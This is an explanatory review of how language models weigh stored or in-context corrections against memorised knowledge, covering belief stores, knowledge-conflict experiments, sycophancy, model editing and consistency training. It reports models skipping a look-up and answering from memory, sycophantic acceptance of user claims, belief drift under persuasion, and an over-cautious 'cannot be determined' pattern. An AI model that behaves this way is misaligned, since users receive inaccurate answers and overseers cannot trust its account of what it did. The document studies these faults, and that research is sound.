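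For 74 such questions, the researchers gave each model four statements. The first version included the newest statement and three unrelated ones, and the second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly in the first version but only 33 in the second. Qwen3-14B fell from 74 to 65. All 50 errors repeated the outdated value.

In the first version, the models accepted a correction that contradicted common knowledge, as long as no sentence in the context supported the old answer. The outdated statements often matched real facts, so the models' weights may have led them to favor those statements. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that their test can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the outdated sentence itself. An earlier result suggests that the combination of the two matters. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze,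 2025) reports that Kortukov and colleagues found in 2024 that a model was more likely to keep its original wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the context. This is a particular danger for a store like BeliefBank, whose outdated entries are the model's own earlier answers.

Retrieving more statements lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy. When the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, or from about 4 statements to about 34, accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was in the context every time. With a longer history, it fell from 69% to 58%.

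These results are another reason to leave outdated sentences out of the context when a question is about the present. A system should also be careful with reminders that repeat a rejected claim, such as "there is no good evidence that a poodle is a bird". Fouilhé and colleagues compared "The capital of Poland is London" with "The capital of Poland is not London" in Pythia, a family of older models. Adding "not" made little difference to the smallest model's preference for London, but in the largest, with 12 billion weights, it cut the share of answers favouring the false capital by 42 percentage points. If the system has a positive replacement, such as "a poodle is a dog", supplying that is safer.

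### When the model skips the store

In BeliefBank, ordinary software searches the store and hands the results to the model. Many agents instead let the model decide when to look something up, so it can answer without looking. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) observed this in GPT-4o-mini. The model had to find the entry for a given key in a store divided into pages. It could first read a list of sections, then a list of the pages in one section, and then the right page. Each attempt ended if it used more than 100,000 tokens.

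The model succeeded 95% of the time with 200 entries consisting of random codes, and every time with numbered items whose values it could easily have guessed. But with 200 encyclopedia entries on real subjects, it succeeded 27% of the time. It ran out of tokens in 22 of the 30 attempts, and in most attempts it never opened a page of entries. According to Mainen, the model already had plausible answers from training and generated these instead of following the steps to the stored ones.

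The errors came from combining familiar subjects with an extra step. Familiar subjects alone can't explain them, because the same model found all the encyclopedia entries when a single list covered all 200. GPT-5.4 made no errors, so newer models may not have this fault, but Mainen tested it only on random codes. A correction has no effect if the model never reads the page it is on. Mainen recommends using language models to help organise a store and ordinary software to look things up in it.

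A model doesn't always use what it successfully looks up. *KARLA* (2026) describes a system that draws on an external knowledge base. The paper reports a test in which each subject's facts were replaced with those of another subject of the same type. Without further training, the system's answers matched the new facts 96.1% of the time. Most of the errors came from looking up the wrong subject or the wrong kind of fact, but the model sometimes gave its memorised answer instead of the retrieved value.

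### Early experiments on knowledge conflict

Researchers have most often studied the third point, where the correction is in the model's input. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same kind. For example, a passage might name Kraków instead of Warsaw as Poland's capital. The models often gave the memorised answer anyway, about 47% of the time according to one later summary.

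Jian Xie and colleagues got a very different result in 2023. They used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed a single such passage about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage describing the original subject, which gives a model clues that something is wrong.

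ClashEval (2024) varied how wrong the passage was by changing the correct figures or names by small or large amounts, using over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Six leading models of the time replaced a correct answer with a false one from the passage more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the error was blatant or when they had been more confident of their original answer.

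### What current models do

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. Before each question he placed one sentence asserting a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In a second version, the model answered the question before seeing the false sentence, which was then presented as a new source that disagreed with its answer. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, he instructed the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent. "Obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest Wikipedia readers, and "famous" subjects are the third with the most.

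| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 64 | 43 | 71 |

The first column is the closest to how a belief store works, because the model is given a stored sentence and then a question. It suggests that a current model will rarely ignore a correction that is alone in its context. This also makes a false entry dangerous, because the model would probably accept it too.

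These figures overstate how often the models abandoned something they knew. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 40%, so on many questions they had no correct answer to abandon. A bare sentence directly above a question also looks like an instruction to use that sentence. The second version changed two things at once, because the model had committed to an answer and the prompt also announced a disagreement. The large effect of the instruction in the last column is harder to attribute to these problems, because the questions and false sentences were the same as in a version that told the models to use only the document. In that version, all five models followed the false sentence every time.

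### Confidence, plausibility, repetition and wording

The famous subjects in the table show the effect of confidence, or at least of how often a fact appeared in training. Llama 4 Maverick gives more direct evidence. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer along with the false sentence, Llama followed the false sentence 83% of the time if that answer was wrong and 57% if it was right. The other four models showed no clear difference. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with public weights and found that larger ones generally relied more on memorised facts. In 17 of the models, the memorised capital prevailed clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot. The largest model showed no such pattern, perhaps because it had learned even rare facts well.

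Sun and colleagues tested how the plausibility of a contradicting passage affects whether a model keeps its original view. They used only questions that the model answered consistently across several wordings. If a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the planet's gravity and an implausible one to a witch's dance party. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 kept its original view 89% of the time with a passage that agreed with it, 72% with an implausible contradiction and 34% with a plausible one.

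This is a much weaker defence than the table's 6% for GPT-5.5 suggests. The studies used different models, but also different texts. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from real passages supporting another acceptable answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence and warned the model about errors. A model may therefore accept a false entry that comes with a convincing explanation, even under an instruction that would lead it to reject a bare assertion.

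Language models resist absurd claims even when the prompt says to accept them. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when answering from an implausible passage than from one that matched its view. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports similar resistance to facts trained into a model's weights. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes recalled the new fact, labeled it fictional and went back to the old answer. A model could also reject a true correction because it sounds absurd.

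Repetition strongly affects older models. In the Pythia family, 85–97% of answers followed the false sentence once a second copy was added, whatever the model's size. Sun and colleagues also found that restating the context made models rely on it more. A store that retrieves three rewordings of one entry may therefore give that entry extra influence on the answer, even if the system has correctly counted them as one piece of evidence.

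The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B false statements about countries' capitals. When they then asked questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?", the model never preferred the memorised capital. When they instead had it complete sentences such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the memorised capital 95% of the time. They gave every model plain text to continue, without chat formatting, so a deployed assistant may be less sensitive to wording. But a developer who tests a belief store with only one form of question could easily conclude that the model always follows the store, or that it never does. Replacing the bare false statement with a longer, fluent passage had a more consistent effect, making all 31 models more likely to follow it, typically by 19 points.

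### Five policies and two cases

Wording and instructions can push a model either way, so developers need to decide which way they want. For example, a store might contain two entries. "Spain are the men's world champions" is true and comes from two independent match reports. "Kraków is the capital of Poland" is false, because the system misread a travel page that called Kraków a former capital. When asked about these facts, a model trained before the 2026 final confidently answers "Argentina" and "Warsaw".

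| Policy | Spain, a true correction | Kraków, a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the store | Right | Wrong |
| Follow the model | Wrong | Right |
| Follow the better-supported side | Right, if the system allows for the title having changed hands | Right, if it allows for how rarely capitals change |
| Look for further evidence | Right, if it finds a reliable recent source | Right, if it finds a reliable source |
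| Withhold judgement and report both | No answer, but the user hears about Spain | No answer, and needless doubt about Warsaw |

The first two policies each fail one case, and no adjustment can fix this. In both cases a confident model contradicts a stored sentence, so a rule based only on which claim came from the store and which came from the model must favor the same source in both.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found real models close to both extremes. They gave models multiple-choice questions and a claim that contradicted the model's original answer. The claim was false on half the questions and correct on the other half, where the model had originally been wrong. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 27%. If both halves counted equally, Sonnet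 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false claims, and Opus 5 can't have accepted more than 54% of the correct ones.

Limiting trust by source is a more refined rule, but it can fail in the same way if the limits are fixed. Singh's memory works this way. In a small coding assistant, it resisted a false claim from an untrusted web page but gave the wrong answer when a true correction arrived through a low-trust channel.

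To follow the better-supported side, the system has to compare the model's confidence with the strength of the entry and also estimate how likely the fact is to have changed since the model's training text was written. A model may be 99% confident that Argentina holds the title because its training text was unanimous, but that figure reflects who held the title when that text was written.

Suppose it gives Spain a 10% chance of being champions before reading any reports, because there has been a tournament since the model's training and several teams could have won. It gives Kraków a 0.1% chance of being the capital. A report arrives for each claim, and both reports are 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, Spain's odds rise from 1/9 to 19/9, a degree of belief of 0.68, and a second independent report raises it to 0.98. For Kraków the first report gives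 only about 0.02. Even a second one would leave it at 0.27, so the system would still answer "Warsaw". Reports of the same quality thus lead to opposite decisions, and both are right. (The numbers are invented.)

A system could ask the model for a rough estimate of how often such facts change. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes an experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which models reasoned about change when a fact had recently changed but hardly ever when it was stable. This reasoning rarely affected their final answers, but it might be more useful as an input to the software that compares the store and the model.

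Looking for further evidence handles both cases if the system can find a good source, but there often isn't one for private facts such as Ana's address. It also takes time, and the system must first detect the disagreement by asking the model the question without any stored beliefs in the context and comparing the two answers, which takes at least one extra call. Checking every question this way would be wasteful, but it makes more sense for facts that change, for entries with a single source, and before an agent does something it can't undo.

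A system that withholds judgement avoids asserting a falsehood but also fails to assert the truth. This is reasonable when the evidence is balanced and a mistake would be serious, for instance when a stored drug dose differs from the model's. The system should then show the user both claims and their sources. Developers can't rely on models to do this unprompted. *BlindToChange* cites earlier work in which models rarely mentioned that two equally credible Wikipedia passages disagreed. An agent also can't withhold judgement forever if it has to act on one of the claims, for example to send a parcel.

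### Corrections from people

Users can supply the further evidence, and two systems from 2022 stored users' corrections for reuse with a frozen model. Aman Madaan, Niket Tandon and colleagues built MemPrompt around GPT-3, which sometimes misinterpreted requests. It might answer a request for a word similar to "good" with "wood", which sounds similar. The user could explain that "similar" referred to meaning, and MemPrompt would save the explanation with the question. When a later question resembled the saved one, the system added the explanation to the prompt. In tests with simulated users, this substantially improved GPT-3's accuracy on word questions and ethical judgements.

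TeachMe, built by Bhavana Dalvi Mishra, Oyvind Tafjord and Peter Clark, stored corrections to the model's beliefs about the world. It showed users a chain of reasoning for its answer so they could find the faulty step. For example, if the system reasoned that a magnet attracts copper because magnets attract all metals, the user could point out that copper isn't magnetic, and TeachMe would store this and add it to the context of related questions. With simulated feedback on a quarter of the training questions, it came within 1% of the score it reached with feedback on all of them. After real users taught it, its performance on questions they hadn't seen improved by more than 15%. BeliefBank's brief trial of human correction had also shown benefits beyond the corrected entries.

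The two systems stored different kinds of information, and users have more authority over one kind than the other. Users know what they meant by "similar", so MemPrompt could safely let their explanations override the model's interpretation. The same goes for their preferences. But a user can be wrong about magnets, and TeachMe would then apply the error to every related question.

Later research has paid more attention to mistaken users, usually in work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure, such as "are you sure?", from a message that supplies new evidence. A belief store could apply this distinction before it changes an entry, by checking the entry when a user expresses doubt and counting a document as evidence.

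Shapira and colleagues found that current models already treat a user's claim partly as evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 followed false claims from credible outside sources more often than false claims from the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The models behaved much the same whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer, which suggests that a wish to please the user explains little of this behaviour.

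Telling the model to resist users is therefore a poor safeguard for a belief store. When Shapira and colleagues gave models this instruction, the models also adopted fewer claims from trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four models above). Showing the model where an entry came from is more promising. Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, so they can respond to reliability information, which BeliefBank never passed on.

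However, the system has to attach that information itself. When a user reported that a look-up tool had returned an answer, most models followed that answer nearly as often as one the tool had actually returned. If the store copied the user's sentence without recording who wrote it, a model could treat a mistaken or dishonest user's report as a real tool result for every later question.

### Which entries should decide the answer

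Under the test of use, a stored sentence counts towards what a system believes only if changing it changes the system's answers to relevant questions. A store that the model does not use fails this test, even if its entries are accurate. A correction also fails if it reaches the context but the model answers from the outdated sentence next to it.

Passing the test every time would also be a bad sign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 99% of the false sentences placed before a question, so with a store attached it might pass almost perfectly, but it would also repeat nearly every mistake in the store. A person who changed their mind whenever they read a new sentence would be responding to text with little regard for whether it was true.

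A better test would make two changes to the store, one with strong support and one with weak support. If the system believes things for reasons, only the well-supported change should alter its answer. For example, replacing "Argentina" with "Spain" based on two match reports should change the answer, but replacing "Warsaw" with "Kraków" based on one travel page should not.

When the system resists a weak entry, it should also correct its store by marking the entry as doubtful and checking the travel page again. If it answers "Warsaw" but leaves "Kraków is the capital of Poland" marked as true, the store no longer describes what the system believes, and the entry may still cause a wrong answer when someone asks for train times to the Polish capital.

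## Coherence from the model's weights instead of a store

BeliefBank's solver had many inconsistencies to repair because the model it worked with, Macaw, often contradicted itself. A store is less useful if newer models already give consistent answers. Where their answers are inconsistent, developers could also correct the model itself by changing its weights.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

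In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist view of belief. If a model holds a belief with a certain strength, an observer who infers that strength from some of the model's answers should be able to predict its other answers.

They used three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each subject had 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, in different formats. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these also set the risks or stakes. For the kidney patients, three of the 12 amounted to the same decision:

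- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a real case costs four times as much as screening a healthy person.

If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 0.2. The costs in the third prompt give the same threshold. A model that puts the risk at 25% should therefore answer yes to all three prompts, and no to three similar prompts with a threshold of 33.3%.

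For each case, Smolin and Wilder fitted a single hidden number *z*, from 0 to 1, to stand for the model's degree of belief. They assumed that *z* affects each decision as follows:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of *z*)

Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated these values on some cases and then tested them on new ones. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

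For the most capable models, the prediction put about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. It accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers (*R*²). Weaker models scored far lower on both measures. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference. For the strongest models, the formula also worked on subjects and types of decision that the researchers had left out when fitting it, accounting for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation.

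The best models could also report the hidden number fairly well. The probability they stated when asked directly achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined. This partly answers the worry that the numbers in memories such as BeliefMem mean no more than "probably", because a capable model's number helps predict its decisions, although it may still be badly calibrated.

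Weaker models were more sensitive to framing. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. Their answers in each framing still rose and fell with the same hidden number, so Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models lack beliefs. A person who dislikes gambling might show the same pattern. The framing effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models illustrated in the paper.

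Reasoning changed the beliefs of the two models tested for this, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model reasoned about a case five times without having to give a probability, then gave five separate probabilities after each piece of reasoning. In a typical case, about half the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief store that records one answer may therefore record the result of one particular train of thought. Asking several times and storing the average would give a steadier value but take more computation.

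However, Smolin and Wilder treat each case as a separate question, so their experiment doesn't test whether a model's beliefs about different sentences are consistent with each other, which was BeliefBank's main concern. A model could give each of five players in the same game a 60% chance of being a werewolf, although the game has only two werewolves, and all its decisions could still be predictable. The experiment also uses single decisions, so it can't show whether a model would hold the same belief in another session.

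### Rewording, negation and implication

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested some of these logical relations. They wrote 350 questions that could be answered "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and reworded each in four ways. The rewordings include the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", and double negation, as in "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" They also include the passive voice, which changes the grammar but not the logic.

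The table shows percentages. In the last three columns, the model had to get both the original question and the reworded one right.

| Model | Original question | All five versions | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
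| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

If GPT-5.4-mini had made errors independently and at the same low rate on every version, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time. It did so 60% of the time, and nearly all the extra errors came from logical rewordings rather than grammatical ones. Reasoning helped the smaller model a lot. It also helped GPT-5.4 outside one category, questions about "all" and "some", raising its score for all five versions from 85.7% to 97.7%. In that category, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, which is why reasoning seems not to have helped it overall. These errors reflect excessive caution, which is a different fault from self-contradiction.

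A store would be poorly suited to fixing these errors. The entry "cats are mammals" answers the question with two negations only if the system recognises that the question is about that entry. That requires interpreting the negations, which is what the model got wrong. People also have trouble with such sentences, so a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it has no settled view about cats.

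In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before a question without changing the question itself. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compared 30 answers to the plain question with 30 answers given after such sentences, and scored how little the answers changed. Across 16 models, stable answers were more likely to be correct. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a correct answer had a higher stability score than an incorrect one about 82% of the time. The models' stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. On questions about school statistics, stability did little better than chance, at 60%.

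A model's stated confidence can therefore predict its decisions without showing whether the model is right. A belief store could instead use the stability of the model's answers as the strength of an entry, if its developers were willing to generate dozens of answers to each question. They would also have a reason to keep the store's context short, since even a harmless sentence can change some answers.

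### Drift in long conversations

All these tests use short prompts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on an issue, had them talk or read at length, then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When the other model used deliberate persuasion techniques, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. After reading up to 80,000 words by political writers, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on subjects such as gun control, and five other models changed between 7% and 18% of theirs. The models changed less when they did their own research on the web.

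The models' actions also changed, but not always by as much as their stated views. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40% of its action choices, far more than it changed its stated views. Stated views changed early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as it grew longer.

These questions are all contested, so the figures don't show that a model would stop believing that Warsaw is in Poland after a long chat. A change isn't always a fault, since a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. *BeliefShift* (2026) describes a test meant to separate revision based on evidence from drift caused by conversational pressure, with and without retrieval from a memory. A store can help by keeping the earlier position, so that software can detect the change and check what caused it. But if the system just saves each new answer, the stored position will drift along with the model's.

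*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to choose a number and keep it secret while someone tried to guess it. The choice drifted at rates from 17% to 100% across models, and for most models it changed at least once in every dialogue. This drift makes sense because the model keeps only the text between turns, and the number isn't in the text. The paper describes training models to keep later choices close to the first one. Storing the sentence "the secret number is 37" would be a simpler solution, and a system could store anything else it decides while working in the same way.

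### Two places to look for a degree of belief

Before developers change a belief in the weights, they need to know how strongly the model holds it. Hofweber and colleagues propose a formula that uses token probabilities to compare how likely the model is to agree or disagree directly after the question. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice. They prefer not to instruct the model to answer in one word, because that would change the text it is continuing.

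They also keep the measure separate from remarks such as "I am quite sure". If a model says it is certain but its probabilities give 0.6, it has arguably broken a norm of coherence, and researchers can detect this only if the measure excludes the remark.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model could express 80% confidence that Beyoncé's last album is "Cowboy Carter". It could give a probability of 0.8 to the answer "Cowboy Carter", or a probability of 1 to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". The difference matters for changing a belief, because if developers want 95% confidence and raise the first probability, the model may still say that it is 80% sure. Hase and colleagues think it is unclear which way a given model uses.

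For capable models that reason before they answer, Smolin and Wilder's results favour using the stated number. The token probabilities straight after the question describe the model before it has reasoned, and reasoning can change the answer considerably. Outsiders also can't calculate these probabilities for a closed model whose developer doesn't publish them.

### Editing one fact

Model editing usually starts from a fact with three parts, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). Developers give the model the prompt "Beyoncé's latest album is" and adjust the weights in small steps until it produces the new answer. They want related answers to change where they should and all other answers to stay the same. Hase and colleagues describe 12 open problems with model editing, in three groups.

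The first group of problems concerns what the edited model ought to believe. An edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots leaves open whether they are both American, both Canadian or something else. The edit also comes without a source, so the model has no way to judge whether to accept it. And since tracing every consequence takes computing time, someone must decide how far to trace them for the sake of coherence. A belief store faces the same problems, except that it can record sources. In the Obama and Trudeau case, its solver would choose whichever answer carried the lower penalty.

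The second group of problems concerns test data. Experts may disagree about how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous, and an average of their guesses can misrepresent them all. Claims in existing tests can be very vague, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Most tests also make a model replace a true answer with a false one, although in practice people usually need to replace a false answer with a true one.

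The third group casts doubt on whether a model has beliefs to edit. The model may imitate many different writers, so it isn't clear whose belief an edit changes. Even if it has beliefs of its own, its training hasn't taught it to revise them, and there is little reason to expect a few more steps of training on word prediction to revise them rationally.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues avoided disputes about the right answers by building an artificial world in which they could calculate those answers. They generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts, using names and relations from Wikidata, a public database. Some facts made others more likely; where people studied, for instance, affected their probable occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on this text until it could reproduce over 90% of the facts. They also set up an ideal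 Bayesian reasoner, which learned from the same text by counting.

In an invented example, the statement that Arthur Green studied at school A appears eight times in the text, and the statement that he studied at school B appears twice. C is the only other school. The reasoner starts with a count of 1 for each school, so it gives A a probability of 9/13, or 0.69, and B 3/13, or 0.23. If 70% of people from A are architects and 10% of those from B or C are, the probability that Green is an architect is about 0.52. An edit then changes his school to B. The researchers treat the edit as extra observations of B, adding just enough to raise its probability to 0.95, which is 187 here. The probability that Green is an architect should then fall to about 0.13.

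The language model received the same change through an edit that slightly adjusted some of its weights in 40 steps. The table gives the percentage of its answers that agreed with the ideal reasoner's in cases where the edit should also have changed a second fact about the same subject.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
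| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91 | 90 |
| A dependent fact about another subject | 98 | 98 |

After the edit, the model mostly kept giving the old occupation, which the edit had made wrong, so the fall from 97% to 1% doesn't mean that the edit erased anything. The model's average error in the probability of the dependent fact rose from 0.34 to 0.59. It also didn't carry the edit over to a different wording of the same fact. Across all the edits, the average gap between its probability for a fact and its probability that the sentence stating that fact "is true" widened from 0.40 to 0.52.

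Some of this is due to the small model, which had never properly learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean and so was incoherent before the edit. Hase and colleagues allow that a larger model or a better editing method might do well on the same test. The result still shows that an edit can succeed perfectly on the statement it targets and leave nearly all of that statement's consequences unchanged. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, norms of coherence can still apply to the edited model's state, even though the change came from outside.

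Training on whole documents can give a model a deeper belief than editing its weights directly. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) measured belief depth by whether a model uses a new fact in distantly related questions, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally like the things it already knew. Direct edits to the weights did badly, as did putting the fact in the prompt. Training on many documents written to agree with the fact often succeeded, although facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. To teach a model that Spain won the 2026 final, developers would write match reports, interviews and statistics that all treat the win as fact.

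The result for prompts is a problem for a belief store, which works through the prompt. A stored sentence may produce the right answer to a direct question but have little effect on a question several inference steps away. A solver can compensate only by deriving the distant consequence itself and adding it to the context, and it needs the rules to do so.

### Training for consistency

Teaching a model one fact, however deeply, doesn't make it consistent in general. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to agree with themselves, points out that the usual methods score each answer separately. If a model calls oxygen colourless in one answer and blue in another, the training penalises "blue" for being wrong but adds no penalty for the contradiction. The paper proposes adding one, which in simple form gives:

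total penalty = (penalty for wrong answers) + λ × (penalty for inconsistent answers)

BeliefBank's cost function has the same form but uses the model's original answers instead of correct ones. The first term prevents trivial solutions, such as answering "no" to everything.

Choosing the training method is harder. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) deals with models that judge a situation by several rules, whose verdict on all the rules together should fit their verdicts on each rule. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model on examples of consistent judgements. These examples were hard to produce because the models were so often inconsistent, and the training carried over poorly to new situations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a score determines which ones become more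 likely. Part of the score compares the verdict on the whole set with the verdicts the model gave on each rule before training. If those earlier verdicts were wrong, this part of the score would favour an overall verdict that agrees with the mistakes.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions of itself match its behavior. Suppose a model complies with a request that its stated rule says it would refuse. Training can remove the mismatch by making the model refuse or by loosening the stated rule. Consistency doesn't determine which change is better, just as it didn't determine which answer about oxygen to give up.

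Building the rules of belief revision into training, so that a model kept its beliefs consistent as it learned, would be more direct. *VAL-Bench* (2025) explains that this isn't currently possible because nobody can reliably measure whether two of a model's internal states contradict each other. Training has to compare answers instead, and it can cover only a tiny fraction of the questions users might ask. A program can directly check any two entries in a store, but the resulting consistency doesn't extend to questions outside the store.

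### Store, editing and training compared

| | Belief store | Model editing | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to implications | Good where the system has rules and finds the entries | Almost none in Hase and colleagues' test | Often good for a fact taught through many documents; uncertain for consistency in general |
| Reversal | Restore the old entry | Undo the change to the weights, if developers kept a record of it | Return to an older copy, losing everything learned since |
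| Inspection | Read the entries and their sources | A log shows what developers requested, not what the model now believes | Only by testing the model |
| Cost | A search and a longer prompt for each question, sometimes a solver too | A little computing for each edit, none for each question | High, and due again with each new model |
| Side effects | Irrelevant or false entries can mislead the model | Old consequences remain and contradict the new fact | Can make a model consistently wrong, or disturb other abilities |

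The amount of computing that editing requires is hard to compare exactly. Hase and colleagues know of no research that compares editing methods using equal amounts of computing. Even if a single edit requires little computing, the total grows if developers must make a separate edit for every consequence of a changed belief.

Whether to use a store or change the weights often depends on what the system needs to learn. Ana's address belongs in a store, because it concerns one person, may change next month and may have to be deleted, whereas everyone who uses the model shares its weights. A model that mishandles double negation needs training, since no stored fact will fix the problem. A widely known fact that has changed, such as who the football champions are, could go in either place. Changing the weights has the advantage that a frozen model can keep regenerating an answer that the system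 has deleted from its store. But the change must hold for every wording of the question, and Hase and colleagues' edits didn't hold even when the same claim was reworded using "is true".

Developers could also use the methods in sequence, keeping new corrections in the store and later writing training documents from the entries that have held up. They would have to check those entries first, because deleting an entry from the store would not remove an error that the model had already been trained on. BeliefBank's solver, for example, once concluded that a rat is a cat, and anyone could find that sentence in the store and delete it before training.

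## Whether stored beliefs belong to the system

Suppose a system with a belief store passes every test of behaviour. Its answers agree with one another, change with the evidence and depend on what it has stored. Someone could still say that the system merely consults a good record, as a clerk consults a staff directory without having a belief about everyone in it. Whether that is right depends partly on who is supposed to be doing the believing. There are three candidates:

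- The model is the function that the weights define. It can serve thousands of users at once, and nothing in their stores changes it.
- A running instance is one run of the model on a particular context, including any stored beliefs in the prompt. It ends when the answer is complete.
- The whole system is the model together with the store, the search software and any solver. It lasts as long as these parts keep working together.

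Whether a claim about belief is true can depend on whether it is about the model, a running instance, or the whole system. With an empty context, a model may answer that oxygen is blue. An instance with the entry "oxygen is colourless" in its context may answer correctly, and the whole system will do so whenever its search finds the entry. The model has no information about a private fact such as "Ana works in Lyon", so if anything believes that fact while no instance is running, it must be the whole system.

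### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a record outside someone's head can contain their beliefs is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Imagining a shape turned through 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button that turns it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They think we would count using the implant as part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

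Under what philosophers call the parity principle, something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

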